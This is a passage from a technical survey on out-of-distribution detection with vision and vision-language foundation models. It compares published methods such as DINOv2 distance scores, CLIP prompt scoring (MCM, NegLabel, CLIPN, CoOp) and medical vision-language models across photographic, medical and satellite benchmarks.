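Comparing three sizes of one model family can't separate the effect of size from that of training data or method. Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi (2024), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, compared many more kinds of pretraining. They split collections of textures, aerial images, scenes, car models and everyday objects, randomly assigning about half the classes in each to ID and the rest to OOD. ID and OOD images then come from the same collection, so a detector can't succeed by recognizing which collection an image came from.

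With a ViT-B encoder pretrained on ImageNet's thousand classes, label-based training gave an average AUROC of 0.705 and DINO gave 0.730. A larger transformer trained with labels on ImageNet-21k reached 0.707, so more labelled data and a larger model barely helped here. DINOv2 reached 0.798, but it differs from the first DINO model in size, data and training method, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these produced the gain.

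Even DINOv2 had an FPR95 of 66.7%, so it accepted two thirds of the images from unseen classes. Summarizing each ID class by ten cluster centres lowered this only to 62.6%. These results are much worse than those on ImageNet-200, and the tasks are arguably closer to clinical ones, since telling two car models apart depends on small details in otherwise similar pictures.

When the test images came from the same source as the ID images, fine-tuning DINOv2 on the labeled ID classes raised the average AUROC from 0.798 to 0.886, consistent with the 2021 finding that fine-tuning helps. Fine-tuning helped less in other tests. When the visual style also changed, for example from drawings to photographs, it raised AUROC from 0.713 to 0.748 but worsened FPR95 from 80.8% to 83.2%. With ImageNet as ID and other photo collections as OOD, frozen DINOv2 had an AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.904 for the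 best fine-tuned version.

Cappio Borlino and colleagues also averaged the weights of the frozen and fine-tuned DINOv2 models. The averaged model scored 0.891 within one source and 0.786 when the style changed, better than either model alone in both cases. A hospital that expects new scanners might try this, but these tests did not involve scanners.

### CLIP and DINOv2 on similar classes

Captions rarely describe the details that distinguish one species of bird from another, so CLIP should struggle with unknown classes that look like known ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), using OpenImages, a large collection of labelled photographs. They randomly chose 1,000 classes as ID and another 1,000 as OOD, then built a harder OOD set from classes in the same broader categories as the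 ID ones.

Frozen DINOv2 with nearest neighbours had an FPR95 of 8.16% on the random classes and 17.23% on the related ones. The best CLIP-based method had 9.87% and 29.87%. As expected, CLIP was nearly as good on the random classes, which are easier, and clearly worse on the related ones. However, their AUROCs on the related classes were almost the same, 96.38% for DINOv2 and 95.76% for CLIP.

The scoring method accounts for some of DINOv2's lead. When Zhao and colleagues replaced nearest neighbours with the highest class probability, DINOv2's FPR95 on the related classes rose to 54.32%. The CLIP methods in this test all used class outputs or text prompts, and Cappio Borlino and colleagues found that on unseen classes from the same source, CLIP's image features worked much better with nearest neighbours than with class names. The experiment therefore compares two combinations of encoder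 and scoring method.

Another result from Zhao and colleagues needs more caution. With ImageNet as ID, they report an average FPR95 of 8.9% for DINOv2 on NINCO and ImageNet-O, whose images they describe as extremely similar to ImageNet's classes. Yet the same detector accepted as ID 42.78% of photographs from Places, a collection of scenes. Janiak and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 42.4% for DINOv2 on NINCO, using the Mahalanobis distance. The different detection score might explain part of the gap between the two papers, but a nearly fivefold difference is hard to accept without a replication.

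Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet raised DINOv2's classification accuracy from 81.70% to 85.96% but barely improved OOD detection. Average FPR95 fell from 29.27% to 28.34% because a large improvement on textures outweighed slightly worse results on the other three OOD sets. Zhao and colleagues suspected that a thousand classes are too many to separate at once. They copied the encoder's last block several times, trained each copy on a group of related classes, and added a router that sends each image to one copy. Combined with a matching form of data augmentation, this lowered average FPR95 to 17.01%. The method needs labels and a training run. The four OOD sets consist mostly of scenes, textures and plants, so the result provides little evidence about near shifts.

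### Earlier layers of the encoder

A detector normally uses the encoder's final output. Earlier layers retain more information about texture and local shape, which might help when an unknown object differs from familiar ones mainly in detail. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) passed each layer's features through the model's own final classification or projection step and scored the resulting class probabilities. With ImageNet as the in-distribution dataset, the last layer was the best single layer for most of the seven types of encoder tested.

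Averaging the scores of several layers improved detection, but the gain depended on the encoder. CLIP's smaller models improved consistently because their layers differed from one another but mostly predicted the same class. DINOv2 improved less reliably, and transformers trained with labels hardly changed. In one larger CLIP model, adding too many layers made detection worse.

To choose layers without OOD images, Meza De la Jara and colleagues computed the averaged score of unlabelled ID images for every candidate combination, made a histogram of the scores, and picked the combination whose histogram had the lowest entropy, meaning the scores were most concentrated. The obvious weakness of this criterion is that a combination that gave every image the same score, ID or OOD, would have the lowest possible entropy and detect nothing. It still did well for CLIP ViT-B/16, lowering the average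 FPR95 on four OOD sets from 42.27% to 30.70%. Most of the improvement came from textures, where the rate fell from 57.34% to 25.51%. On SUN, a collection of scenes, the rate rose from 37.41% to 45.58%.

They also report gains of more than 7 points on near shifts. But the best layers changed with the in-distribution data set, so a combination chosen on photographs may not suit X-rays or street scenes. All these scores come from class probabilities, so the experiments don't show whether a Mahalanobis distance on DINOv2's middle layers would help.

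### How training on one kind of image hides far shifts

A hospital might skip the separate encoder and measure distances in the features of its own classifier. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can fail even on far shifts. Suppose a network is trained to classify tissue in colon slides. Every slide has the same stain and comes from the same kind of microscope, so features that describe the stain or the microscope don't help to tell the classes apart. Training does nothing to preserve these features, and regularization tends to remove them. But they are exactly the features that separate a chest X-ray from the slides, so a distance measured without them can miss the X-ray.

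The effect shows up in the covariance matrix. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along axis i, the effective rank is

r = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The effective rank r is 4 when four axes contribute equally and near 1 when one axis dominates. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, on six classes of colon tissue and found an effective rank of 5.2. A network needs only five axes to separate six class means. Six of their eight data sets, which ranged from kidney tissue to satellite images and food, showed the same collapse. The garbage and rock data sets, whose classes are more visually varied, did not.

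The Mahalanobis distance magnifies deviations along low-variance axes, which should help detection, but it helps little if the network has also shrunk the deviations of OOD images along those axes. The constant that developers add to the variances limits the magnification further.

Yang and colleagues' remedy uses a frozen DINOv2 as a teacher during training. For each training image x, they take the teacher's feature vector u(x), subtract the mean μ over all training images, and remove the directions in which the class means differ:

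r(x) = (I − P)(u(x) − μ)

Here P projects onto the directions spanned by the class means. What remains describes the image apart from its class, including its style and how it was acquired. A small extra network h tries to predict r(x) from the classifier's features z, and the training loss becomes

classification loss + 1 − cos(h(z), r(x))

The classifier can lower the second part only if its features keep the information that ordinary training would discard. The developer removes the teacher and the extra network after training, so the finished system runs as fast as before. On the colon slides, the effective rank rose from 5.2 to 12.1.

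The table gives the average FPR95 over the eight data sets with Mahalanobis scoring. Yang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, so each figure is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD.

| Features | Other kinds of image | Unseen classes of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 25.55% | 70.12% |
| ResNet-50, with teacher | 13.94% | 59.07% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 22.30% | 68.30% |
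| DINOv2, fine-tuned with teacher | 21.46% | 64.17% |
| DINOv2, frozen | 1.09% | 81.21% |

Frozen DINOv2 detects images of the wrong kind almost perfectly, but ordinary fine-tuning removes much of that ability. For unseen classes, such as an unfamiliar tissue type in a colon slide, the ranking reverses, with frozen DINOv2 last. None of the five models is usable for detecting unseen classes, because even the best one flags more than half of the normal images. Training with a teacher model helped the fine-tuned DINOv2 much less than it helped the ResNet, probably because the DINOv2 teacher and student started from the same weights.

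Yang and colleagues attribute the failure on unseen classes to self-supervised features, which they say have no structure that separates classes. That seems too strong, given how well DINOv2 separated related classes in OpenImages. Their teacher was the smallest DINOv2 model, with an AUROC of 62.31% on unseen classes, and the small DINOv3 also did poorly on SSB-hard and NINCO. Half of their data sets, including both tissue sets, have images of 64 × 64 pixels or smaller. A larger DINOv2 or sharper tissue images might narrow the gap, but they tested neither.

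### Has the encoder already seen the unknowns?

The web photographs used to train an encoder probably include many of the objects that a benchmark treats as unknown. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, measured how this affects OOD detection. They trained a linear CIFAR-100 classifier on top of each ImageNet-pretrained encoder and used photographs of 30 ImageNet classes as the OOD images. None of these photographs were in the pretraining data, which did include many others of the same classes.

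With the highest class probability as the score, the AUROC was 89.54% for a small vision transformer pretrained with labels and 56.62%, barely better than chance, for the same architecture pretrained with DINO. On low-resolution scenes unlike anything in ImageNet, DINO did better, with 78.19% compared with 73.90% for the label-trained encoder. DINO also classified the ID images slightly better, so it wasn't a worse encoder overall.

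Miyai and colleagues attribute the failure to where the features lie. Training with labels packs each pretraining class into a tight group, which tends to fall outside the regions that the new classifier assigns to its own classes. Self-supervised training scatters the images more, and some land inside those regions. The individual vectors are still distinctive, so Miyai and colleagues recommend ignoring the classifier's boundaries and running nearest neighbours on the frozen features. This explanation is consistent with the large gap between DINOv2's two scores on OpenImages.

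If exposure during pretraining makes the vectors of unknown objects more distinctive, distance scores may look better on photographs than they would in a clinic. This is an inference. DINOv3's pretraining data probably includes many pictures of the animals and tools in SSB-hard, so the model may have learned to distinguish them from similar-looking ones. It has had far less chance to learn how a rare retinal disease differs from a common one. Zhao and colleagues found something similar within ImageNet, where DINOv2 represented certain classes poorly. They suspected that its pretraining data contained too few examples of those classes, but did not count the examples.

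Detecting far shifts seems to depend less on whether the encoder saw similar images in training. Yang and colleagues included chest X-rays among their other image types because X-rays lie outside DINOv2's usual domain, and the frozen encoder's average error stayed near 1%. An encoder may not need to represent X-rays well to separate them from colon slides.

Images from the web probably cover road scenes less well than ordinary photographs but better than rare diseases. Street scenes and most objects that could end up on a road are common on the web, but a mattress lying across a motorway at night, seen from a moving car, is not. None of the comparisons here used road images, so we can only guess how much of DINOv3's gain would carry over.

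A direct test would count how often each disease or hazard appears in the pretraining data, then check whether the frequent ones are easier to detect than rare ones that look equally different from the ID images. Outsiders can't do this for CLIP because OpenAI has kept its training pairs private.

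## Scoring an image against text prompts

A distance score needs ID images to measure from, and a hospital may have few it can use. With a vision-language model such as CLIP, the developer can instead describe the ID classes in words and check how well each new image matches the descriptions. In their survey, Miyai and colleagues call such a method zero-shot if it uses no ID images, even if it is trained on other data.

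### From class names to a score

The developer writes a prompt for each of the K ID classes. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, put each class name into the sentence "this is a photo of a …". An eye clinic might write "a fundus photograph showing diabetic retinopathy". The text encoder turns prompt i into a vector tᵢ, which the detector stores. The image encoder turns each new image into a vector z, and the detector computes its cosine similarity to every prompt:

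sᵢ = (z · tᵢ) / (‖z‖ ‖tᵢ‖)

The simplest score is the maximum similarity, the largest of s₁ to s_K. A high value means that the image looks familiar, so the detector flags images whose value is too low. Ming and colleagues proposed maximum concept matching (MCM), which puts the similarities through a softmax first:

MCM = maximum over i of exp(sᵢ/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ))

The temperature τ sets how strongly the softmax exaggerates differences between the similarities, and Ming and colleagues set it to 1. They choose a threshold that about 95% of ID images score above, so even a zero-shot detector needs some ID images before use. The prompt with the highest similarity also gives the predicted class.

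Suppose a clinic has two prompts, one for diabetic retinopathy and one for normal eyes:

| Image | Similarity to each prompt | Maximum similarity | MCM, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy (ID) | 0.30, 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.5200 |
| Related but unseen disease | 0.29, 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.5175 |
| Unrelated photograph | 0.21, 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.5025 |

For the first image, exp(0.30) is 1.350 and exp(0.22) is 1.246, so the score is 1.350/(1.350 + 1.246) = 0.520. The unseen disease scores only 0.0025 lower. If a slightly blurred photograph of diabetic retinopathy had a similarity of 0.28 instead of 0.30, it would score lower than the unseen disease.

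With two prompts, MCM depends only on the gap between the two similarities. A photograph of a dog with similarities of 0.12 and 0.03 would score 0.5225, higher than the ID image, although it matches neither prompt. Scoring by maximum similarity instead would flag it. With only one prompt, MCM is 1 for every image, so it can't detect OOD images.

With more prompts, a simple approximation shows what MCM measures at τ = 1. Because the similarities differ by small amounts, the score is close to

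(1 + s_max − s_mean) / K

so it ranks images by how far the best-matching prompt stands above the average prompt. A low temperature gives more weight to the runner-up. Take an ID image with similarities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.15, perhaps because two of the classes look alike, and an OOD image with 0.20, 0.17 and 0.17. At τ = 0.01, about the value that CLIP learns in training, the ID image scores 0.50 and the OOD image 0.91, which is the wrong order. At τ = 1, they score 0.350 and 0.340.

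Ming and colleagues explain the benefit of the softmax in similar terms. An OOD image tends to be about equally similar to every prompt, while an ID image has one similarity that stands out. When there are many classes, the highest similarities of ID and OOD images can overlap even though the gaps between the highest similarity and the others differ. This explanation fits unrelated images better than images of an unseen disease that resembles a known one, because those images also have one similarity that stands out.

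In *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) compared the scores with ImageNet's thousand classes as ID and four image collections covering plants, animals, scenes and textures as OOD. The highest class probability at a learned temperature had an average AUROC of 74.68%, the maximum similarity 88.82% and MCM 90.76%. They took the MCM figure from Ming and colleagues, who used different CLIP weights, so MCM's small lead over maximum similarity is uncertain.

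Having more ID classes seems to make the task harder. MCM wrongly accepted 0.33% of OOD images from the same four collections when Ming and colleagues used ten ImageNet classes as ID, and 32.58% when they used a hundred. The OOD images in these tests were unrelated photographs, which are far shifts, so the low error with ten classes may not carry over to a hospital system with a handful of diagnoses.

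### Adding prompts for what the image is not

MCM compares an image only with descriptions of ID classes, so an image of something else has no better option to match. NegLabel, a method that needs no training, adds one. It searches WordNet, a large dictionary database, for words whose meanings are far from the ID class names, and turns them into extra prompts. The score is the share of the softmax that goes to the ID prompts:

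sum over ID prompts of exp(sᵢ/τ) / sum over all prompts of exp(sᵢ/τ)

Suppose the eye clinic adds the prompt "a photo of a bicycle" and sets τ to 0.01. If the unrelated photograph shows a bicycle and has a similarity of 0.27 to this prompt, its score falls to 0.003. Images of both diseases would score above 0.999 because they have little similarity to the bicycle prompt. A negative prompt for the unseen disease could separate the two diseases, but the clinic would have to know which disease to expect.

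Writing "a photo without a dog" doesn't solve the problem, because CLIP handles negation badly. Wang and colleagues found that the similarities of dog photographs to texts with and without the negation overlapped heavily. Their method, CLIPN, adds a second text encoder and trains it on captioned web images, while the original encoders stay frozen. For image vector f, ordinary text vector gⱼ and negated text vector hⱼ, the probability that class j is absent is

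qⱼ = exp(f · hⱼ/τ) / (exp(f · gⱼ/τ) + exp(f · hⱼ/τ))

Training lowers this probability when the negated text contradicts the image's own caption and raises it when the text comes from another image's caption. It also pushes each caption's vector away from the vector of its negated version.

CLIPN then combines qⱼ with the usual class probabilities pⱼ to get the probability of an unknown class:

p_unknown = 1 − sum over j of (1 − qⱼ) pⱼ

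If an image has class probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and absence probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9, p_unknown is 1 − (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.41. This is below the first class's probability of 0.7, so CLIPN accepts the image as that class. If both absence probabilities were 0.9, p_unknown would be 0.90 and CLIPN would reject the image. CLIPN can therefore still reject an image of an unseen disease that strongly resembles the first class, provided the second text encoder has learned the difference.

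On the ImageNet test, CLIPN's average FPR95 was 31.10%, compared with 42.74% for MCM, though the two methods again used different CLIP weights. Near shifts remained hard for CLIPN, with an FPR95 of 65.98% when Wang and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 classes into ID and OOD groups. They caution that the method's effectiveness on medical and satellite images is uncertain.

### The near-far gap on photographs

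Results on car images show how much the choice of OOD images matters. Ming and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 99.89% for MCM when the ID images showed various car models and the OOD images showed plants, scenes and textures. When Jung and colleagues used half of the car models as ID and the other half as OOD, AUROC was 62.88%. On a similar split of aircraft types it was 28.07%, which means the unknown aircraft usually scored as more familiar than the known ones.

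Over 13 such tests, Jung and colleagues measured averages of 71.03% for MCM, 78.50% for NegLabel and 79.64% for CLIPN. On far shifts from ImageNet, MCM scored 90.82% and NegLabel 94.21%. Negative prompts thus improve detection of some unseen classes, but scores on the 13 tests remain lower than those on far shifts.

*COOkeD* extends the comparison to satellite images and close-ups of textures, which are unlike most of CLIP's pretraining data. CLIP classified only 70.12% of the satellite images correctly, compared with 99.78% for a small network trained on them. The near shifts are held-out classes from the same collection. Each pair in the table gives the AUROC on near shifts, then on far shifts. All results use the same CLIP image encoder.

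| ID images | MCM | NegLabel | COOkeD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 68.90%, 91.33% | 73.15%, 94.65% | 76.28%, 93.48% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 84.60%, 96.90% | 86.08%, 97.96% | 89.09%, 97.72% |
| Satellite images | 71.85%, 86.81% | 65.85%, 98.49% | 92.54%, 99.28% |
| Textures | 61.84%, 86.91% | 55.03%, 90.67% | 79.40%, 97.86% |

On satellite images and textures, NegLabel did better than MCM on far shifts and worse on near ones. Its dictionary words are chosen to be unlike the known classes, which for satellite images are types of land. One of these words can describe a handwritten digit that turns up among the satellite images, but they are unlikely to describe another type of land.

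COOkeD averages the class probabilities of zero-shot CLIP with those of two classifiers trained on labelled ID images: an ordinary network and a linear classifier on CLIP's frozen image features. The score is the entropy of the average, which is high when the individual predictions are uncertain or conflict. Most of the gain on satellite images seems to come from the trained classifiers. In a separate test on satellite images, the linear classifier alone had an AUROC of 96.32% on unseen classes, while matching the same image features with text gave 72.50%. CLIP's image features thus preserved differences between types of land that matching with class names did not fully use.

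A single vector per image also suits pictures of one object better than street scenes. *GL-MCM* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) adds a second score from local image features to cover images with several objects. On ImageNet's thousand classes, this addition raised the near-shift AUROC from 68.90% to 71.03% in *COOkeD*'s comparison. CLIP can also guide a segmentation network that marks road hazards pixel by pixel.

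### Learning the prompts from a few images

If the clinic has some labelled images, it can let training find a better prompt than a person would write. CoOp (Context Optimization) replaces the words around the class name with M vectors that have the same form as the encoder's word vectors:

prompt i = [v₁, v₂, …, v_M, name of class i]

Training adjusts the vectors v₁, …, v_M so that each labelled image matches the prompt for its class, and leaves both encoders frozen. All classes can share the same learned vectors, so a few images per class are enough. The learned vectors need not correspond to any readable sentence.

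CoOp improves classification, but its training doesn't address unknown images. LoCoOp adds a loss term for unknown images without needing examples of them. It finds patches in the training images that don't match the labelled class, such as background, and trains the prompts not to match those patches with any ID class. Background may be a reasonable substitute for an unrelated object, but it's a poor one for an unseen disease, which would appear in the same tissue as the known diseases.

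Jung and colleagues' results fit this expectation. On near shifts, LoCoOp with the maximum similarity averaged 77.55% over the 13 tests, below CoOp's 80.74%. On far shifts, LoCoOp with the GL-MCM score reached 98.13%, compared with 90.82% for zero-shot MCM.

Their own score adds a use for the learned vectors. A low maximum similarity can mean that an image belongs to an unseen class or that it is an unusual image of a known one. To tell these apart, they encode the learned vectors without any class name and call the result c. An unseen class from the same domain tends to match this general description well, while an unusual ID image matches it less. The Contrastive Logit Score subtracts the second similarity from the first:

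score = s_max − β cos(z, c)

β is estimated as the slope of the regression line that predicts s_max from cos(z, c) on the training images alone, so no OOD images are needed. The subtraction raised LoCoOp's average from 77.55% to 81.74% and CoOp's from 80.74% to 81.84%. With a newer prompt-learning method and 16 images per class, it reached 87.07%, slightly above the best score from a conventional vision transformer fine-tuned on the full training sets (86.11%). On satellite images, it scored 79.52%, compared with 50.97% for MCM.

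### Medical vision-language models

CLIP saw few medical images with accurate captions, so a model trained on medical image-text pairs might do better with the same scores. Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested this on three kinds of image:

| Images | ID classes (300 images) | Unseen disease (300 images) | Covariate shift |
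|---|---|---|---|
| Fundus photographs | Normal, diabetic retinopathy | Glaucoma, age-related macular degeneration | 204 ultra-wide-field photographs |
| Lung tissue slides | Benign, adenocarcinoma | Squamous cell carcinoma | 300 colon tissue slides |
| Chest X-rays | Normal, pneumonia | COVID-19 pneumonia | 300 CT images |

In every covariate group, the diagnoses are the same as in the ID set. Another 300 photographs from ImageNet served as the far semantic shift. Ju and colleagues mention four medical data sets but report no results for the fourth, a collection of skin images called ISIC 2019. They also mention five general-purpose models but name only four: Meta CLIP, BioMedCLIP, PMC-CLIP and UniMedCLIP. Three other models each specialize in one field: FLAIR in eye images, QuiltNet in tissue slides and MedCLIP in radiology.

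For a closer comparison, they chose the model that best classified the ID images in each field. They also replaced the plain class names with hierarchical prompts, which describe a diagnosis at up to five levels of detail, such as the imaging method, the anatomy, the diagnostic criteria and the shape of the lesions. Each table cell lists the AUROC in percent for FLAIR on eye images, UniMedCLIP on chest images and QuiltNet on tissue slides, in that order.

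| Score | Unseen disease | Covariate shift | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum similarity | 40.3, 44.0, 60.9 | 42.8, 62.5, 38.1 | 73.8, 47.2, 83.2 |
| MCM | 53.9, 53.7, 55.9 | 42.4, 75.9, 39.8 | 76.4, 62.9, 51.9 |
| MCM, one-level prompts | 61.6, 67.9, 48.6 | 65.6, 79.5, 40.3 | 52.2, 13.3, 69.5 |
| MCM, five-level prompts | 66.7, 71.1, 63.0 | 87.7, 82.5, 37.5 | 82.4, 35.1, 59.3 |
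| CoOp | 70.3, 76.4, 67.2 | 45.6, 83.5, 55.6 | 90.4, 56.2, 66.4 |
| LoCoOp | 72.6, 74.5, 55.6 | 52.3, 71.2, 57.2 | 92.1, 45.7, 63.1 |
| LoCoOp, five-level prompts | 74.1, 77.9, 69.5 | 62.4, 82.9, 49.9 | 88.3, 44.2, 66.7 |

With plain class names as prompts, MCM barely beat chance at detecting unseen diseases for all three models. Medical pretraining was not enough to make class names effective for this task. FLAIR classified the ID eye images with an AUROC of 94.28% but had little ability to reject images of other diseases.

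Detailed prompts helped FLAIR most, raising its AUROC on ultra-wide-field photographs from 42.4% to 87.7%. They did not improve detection of the covariate shift on tissue slides. CoOp and LoCoOp, trained on 50 labelled images per class, raised FLAIR's AUROC on unseen diseases above 70% but left it near chance on ultra-wide-field photographs. Adding five-level prompts to LoCoOp raised the ultra-wide-field AUROC to only 62.4%, well below the result for the same kind of prompts without training. Training prompts on standard photographs may remove some of the benefit of detailed wording, though this test can't show why.

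Far detection can also fail badly. With one-level prompts, UniMedCLIP had an AUROC of about 13% on ImageNet photographs, so in about 87% of pairs of a chest X-ray and a photograph, the detector ranked the X-ray as more anomalous. Ju and colleagues observed that some medical models assign nearly all everyday photographs to a single diagnosis. As with the dog in the two-prompt example, one similarity is then much higher than the other, and MCM scores the image as a confident match. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC on photographs to about 87% but lower it on unseen disease from 67.9% to 32.1%.

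Meta CLIP, which had little medical pretraining, detected the same photographs with an AUROC of 99% but could not classify the medical ID images. A high score on unrelated photographs is therefore not evidence that a model can tell one disease from another.

With only 300 images on each side, an AUROC near 54% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so many of the differences in the table could be due to chance. The chest test has another problem, because a prompt for pneumonia correctly describes an X-ray of COVID-19 pneumonia, and a detector that accepts the X-ray has arguably made no mistake.

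### Matching text with earlier layers

The final output of an image encoder may discard fine texture that matters in a tissue slide. Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that averaging scores from several layers of CLIP can help on photographs. Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to two medical models in *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, computing MCM for each layer. Early layers of UniMedCLIP worked best on tissue slides, and middle layers worked best on brain MRI.

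Rai and colleagues kept the earlier rule of choosing the layers, at most four, whose averaged ID scores have the lowest entropy. That entropy depends on how finely the histogram divides the scores. In one brain test, changing the number of bins changed which layers were chosen and lowered AUROC by up to 19.3 points. They therefore average the entropy over histograms with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins.

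The gains were large where the images differed greatly. With brain MRI as the in-distribution data and UniMedCLIP as the encoder, AUROC rose from 55.2% with ordinary MCM to 100.0% on brain CT scans, and from 8.6% to 99.2% on a farther set of scans. Rai and colleagues label the CT scans a near shift, but MRI and CT are different imaging methods, and Hong and colleagues would reject such scans as a contextual shift.

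The tissue slides are a stricter test. The ID images are small crops of cells from one source, and the near shifts involve other cancers, animal species and laboratories. There the AUROC rose only from 50.5% to 54.6% with UniMedCLIP and fell from 52.7% to 36.4% with BioMedCLIP.

In *CLASP*, Islam, Panambur and colleagues (2026) examined the selection rule across combinations of UniMedCLIP's layers and found that low entropy on the ID tissue slides was only weakly related to near-shift detection. They also point out that these slides form a single class, which they describe with ten synonymous prompts. This undermines MCM, since a typical slide should match all ten about equally well. An MCM score would then depend more on the choice of synonyms than on whether the slide is familiar.

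### Joining text scores with image distances

If the image features preserve differences that the text score misses, a detector can use both. Das, Wasalathilaka and colleagues (2026), in *PROTON*, found that ultra-wide-field eye photographs overlapped with ordinary ones in MCM score but occupied a separate region of FLAIR's feature space. PROTON needs no stored ID images because it collects examples while the detector runs. If an incoming image has a class probability of at least 0.7, PROTON adds its features to a list for that class. The mean of each list, scaled to length 1, serves as a prototype μ_c, and the final score is

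α × (−MCM) + (1 − α) × (1 − maximum over c of z · μ_c)

Here z also has length 1, and a higher score means a more anomalous image. PROTON lowers α when recent MCM scores vary widely, so that the score depends more on the distance.

With FLAIR, PROTON reached an AUROC of 62.7% on unseen diseases (against 53.9% for MCM), 66.3% on ultra-wide-field photographs (against 42.4%) and 84.5% on everyday photographs (against 76.4%). The MCM figures are identical to those of Ju and colleagues, although Das and colleagues state different sizes for two of the test sets, so the MCM results cannot count as an independent replication.

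The problem that motivated the method also weakens it. MCM misses ultra-wide-field photographs because they get high class probabilities, and the method adds images with high class probabilities to its prototypes. The prototypes stayed mostly free of OOD images when 70% of incoming images were ID, but when only 10% were, the AUROC on ultra-wide-field photographs fell to 50.9%. If a clinic switched to a new camera, the method could build its prototypes from the images the clinic wanted to detect.

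Islam and colleagues' method, CLASP, uses a set of unlabelled ID images, so it isn't zero-shot under the survey's definition. It selects layers by how much new information they add about the ID images. It keeps the similarity between every selected layer and every prompt, rather than reducing these similarities to one number. It then appends 32 principal components of the image features and computes a Mahalanobis distance on the resulting vector. With two layers and eight prompts, the vector has 2 × 8 + 32 = 48 numbers, few enough to estimate a covariance matrix from a modest collection of images.

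The chest X-ray test by Islam and colleagues is the most informative comparison here between text and image distances. The ID images show normal lungs or pneumonia, and the near shift consists of X-rays with other findings. They removed duplicates because the two public collections overlap. The table gives AUROCs for UniMedCLIP.

| Score | Other findings | Children's X-rays | Everyday photographs |
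|---|---|---|---|
| MCM, two prompts | 54.20% | 46.76% | 27.56% |
| MCM, eight prompts | 54.18% | 78.43% | 84.62% |
| Layer selection by entropy, eight prompts | 60.37% | 88.25% | 100.00% |
| Mahalanobis, image features only | 62.00% | 99.97% | 100.00% |
| CLASP, eight prompts | 65.40% | 99.89% | 100.00% |

The image features alone detect everyday photographs and children's X-rays almost perfectly, so MCM's failures on these images come from the text score, not the encoder. Adding six prompts raised MCM's AUROC on everyday photographs by 57 points but did not change its result on other findings. With BioMedCLIP and eight prompts, no method exceeded 58% on other findings. For similar classes of everyday photographs, however, Ming and colleagues found that MCM scored 13.1 points higher than a baseline that used only image features. CLIP's captions name many everyday objects, which may explain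 the difference.

Combining text and images helped less than the table suggests. In a separate comparison on the other findings, the 32 components of the image features reached 66.46% without any text, slightly more than the full method. On the tissue slides, the text similarities alone reached 87.95% and the full method 87.54%. The combination didn't beat the better of its two parts in either case, but it is a safer choice for a developer who doesn't know which part will work better.

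CLASP also separated healthy brains from brains with a glioma, a type of tumour, with an AUROC of 99.97%, compared with 51.60% for the Mahalanobis distance on image features. The healthy and diseased scans come from different public collections, so CLASP may have detected differences in scanning or processing rather than the tumours.

A hospital that can train a model has a further option. Yue, Treanor and colleagues (2026), in *DBMF*, trained both a text branch and an image branch on endoscopy pictures of normal anatomy and treated disease and treatment, such as polyp removal, as OOD. The text branch learns to match each image with the prompt for its class and pushes the K prompt vectors apart, towards a cosine similarity of −1/(K − 1), the lowest that all pairs can share. Its score is

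S_text = (s₁ + … + s_K) − 2 s_max

which is low when one prompt matches well and the others don't. The image branch uses the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance. After putting both scores on a common scale, DBMF adds them as S_text + ω S_image.

These are AUROCs on two endoscopy collections, with an image encoder pretrained on ImageNet:

| Score | Kvasir-v2 | GastroVision |
|---|---|---|
| Text branch | 92.28% | 82.12% |
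| Image branch | 92.09% | 82.51% |
| Both | 94.55% | 85.84% |
| Ordinary Mahalanobis detector | 94.50% | 75.68% |

Here the sum did beat each branch on its own. The advantage over an ordinary Mahalanobis detector was large on GastroVision (27 classes) and negligible on Kvasir-v2 (eight classes). On GastroVision, DBMF still accepted 51.90% of the OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of the normal ones. Yue and colleagues trained the encoders on ID images, so the result doesn't show what the frozen features of a medical vision-language model could achieve. They suggest such models as a next step.

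## Measuring whole-image shifts in medical feature spaces

In the chest X-ray test by Islam and colleagues, a distance score computed from image features alone detected everyday photographs and children's X-rays almost perfectly, but its AUROC on unfamiliar findings was only 62%. Other tests without text give a similar ranking. In several of them, a good score on near shifts may reflect a change of scanner more than the new disease.

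### What fine-tuned classifiers detect

OpenMIBOOD, by Gutbrod and colleagues, provides a baseline. It groups 14 medical data sets into three benchmarks, each built around a classifier. The first classifies small crops from cancer slides as dividing cells, lookalikes or neither. The second identifies the instrument in a video frame of gallbladder surgery, and the third distinguishes Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition on brain MRI.

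| ID images | Covariate shift | Near shift | Far shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer slides | Other scanners | Other cancer types, some from dogs, mostly with another scanner or stain | Cervical and breast cells prepared with other stains |
| Gallbladder surgery | Smoke | Other instruments and operations | Bowel polyps, cataract surgery |
| Brain MRI | Another scanner or MRI sequence | Stroke, glioma, brain CT | MRI of the heart or abdomen |

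Gutbrod and colleagues count brain CT as a near shift because an MRI classifier probably can't interpret it reliably, even though the scans show the same patients.

They fine-tuned every model from weights pretrained on ImageNet or, for the brain scans, on the video dataset Kinetics-400. The results therefore describe task-trained classifiers, not frozen foundation models. Four of the 24 scores they tested show the main pattern. Each pair gives the AUROC on near shifts, then on far shifts.

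| Score | Cancer slides | Gallbladder surgery | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
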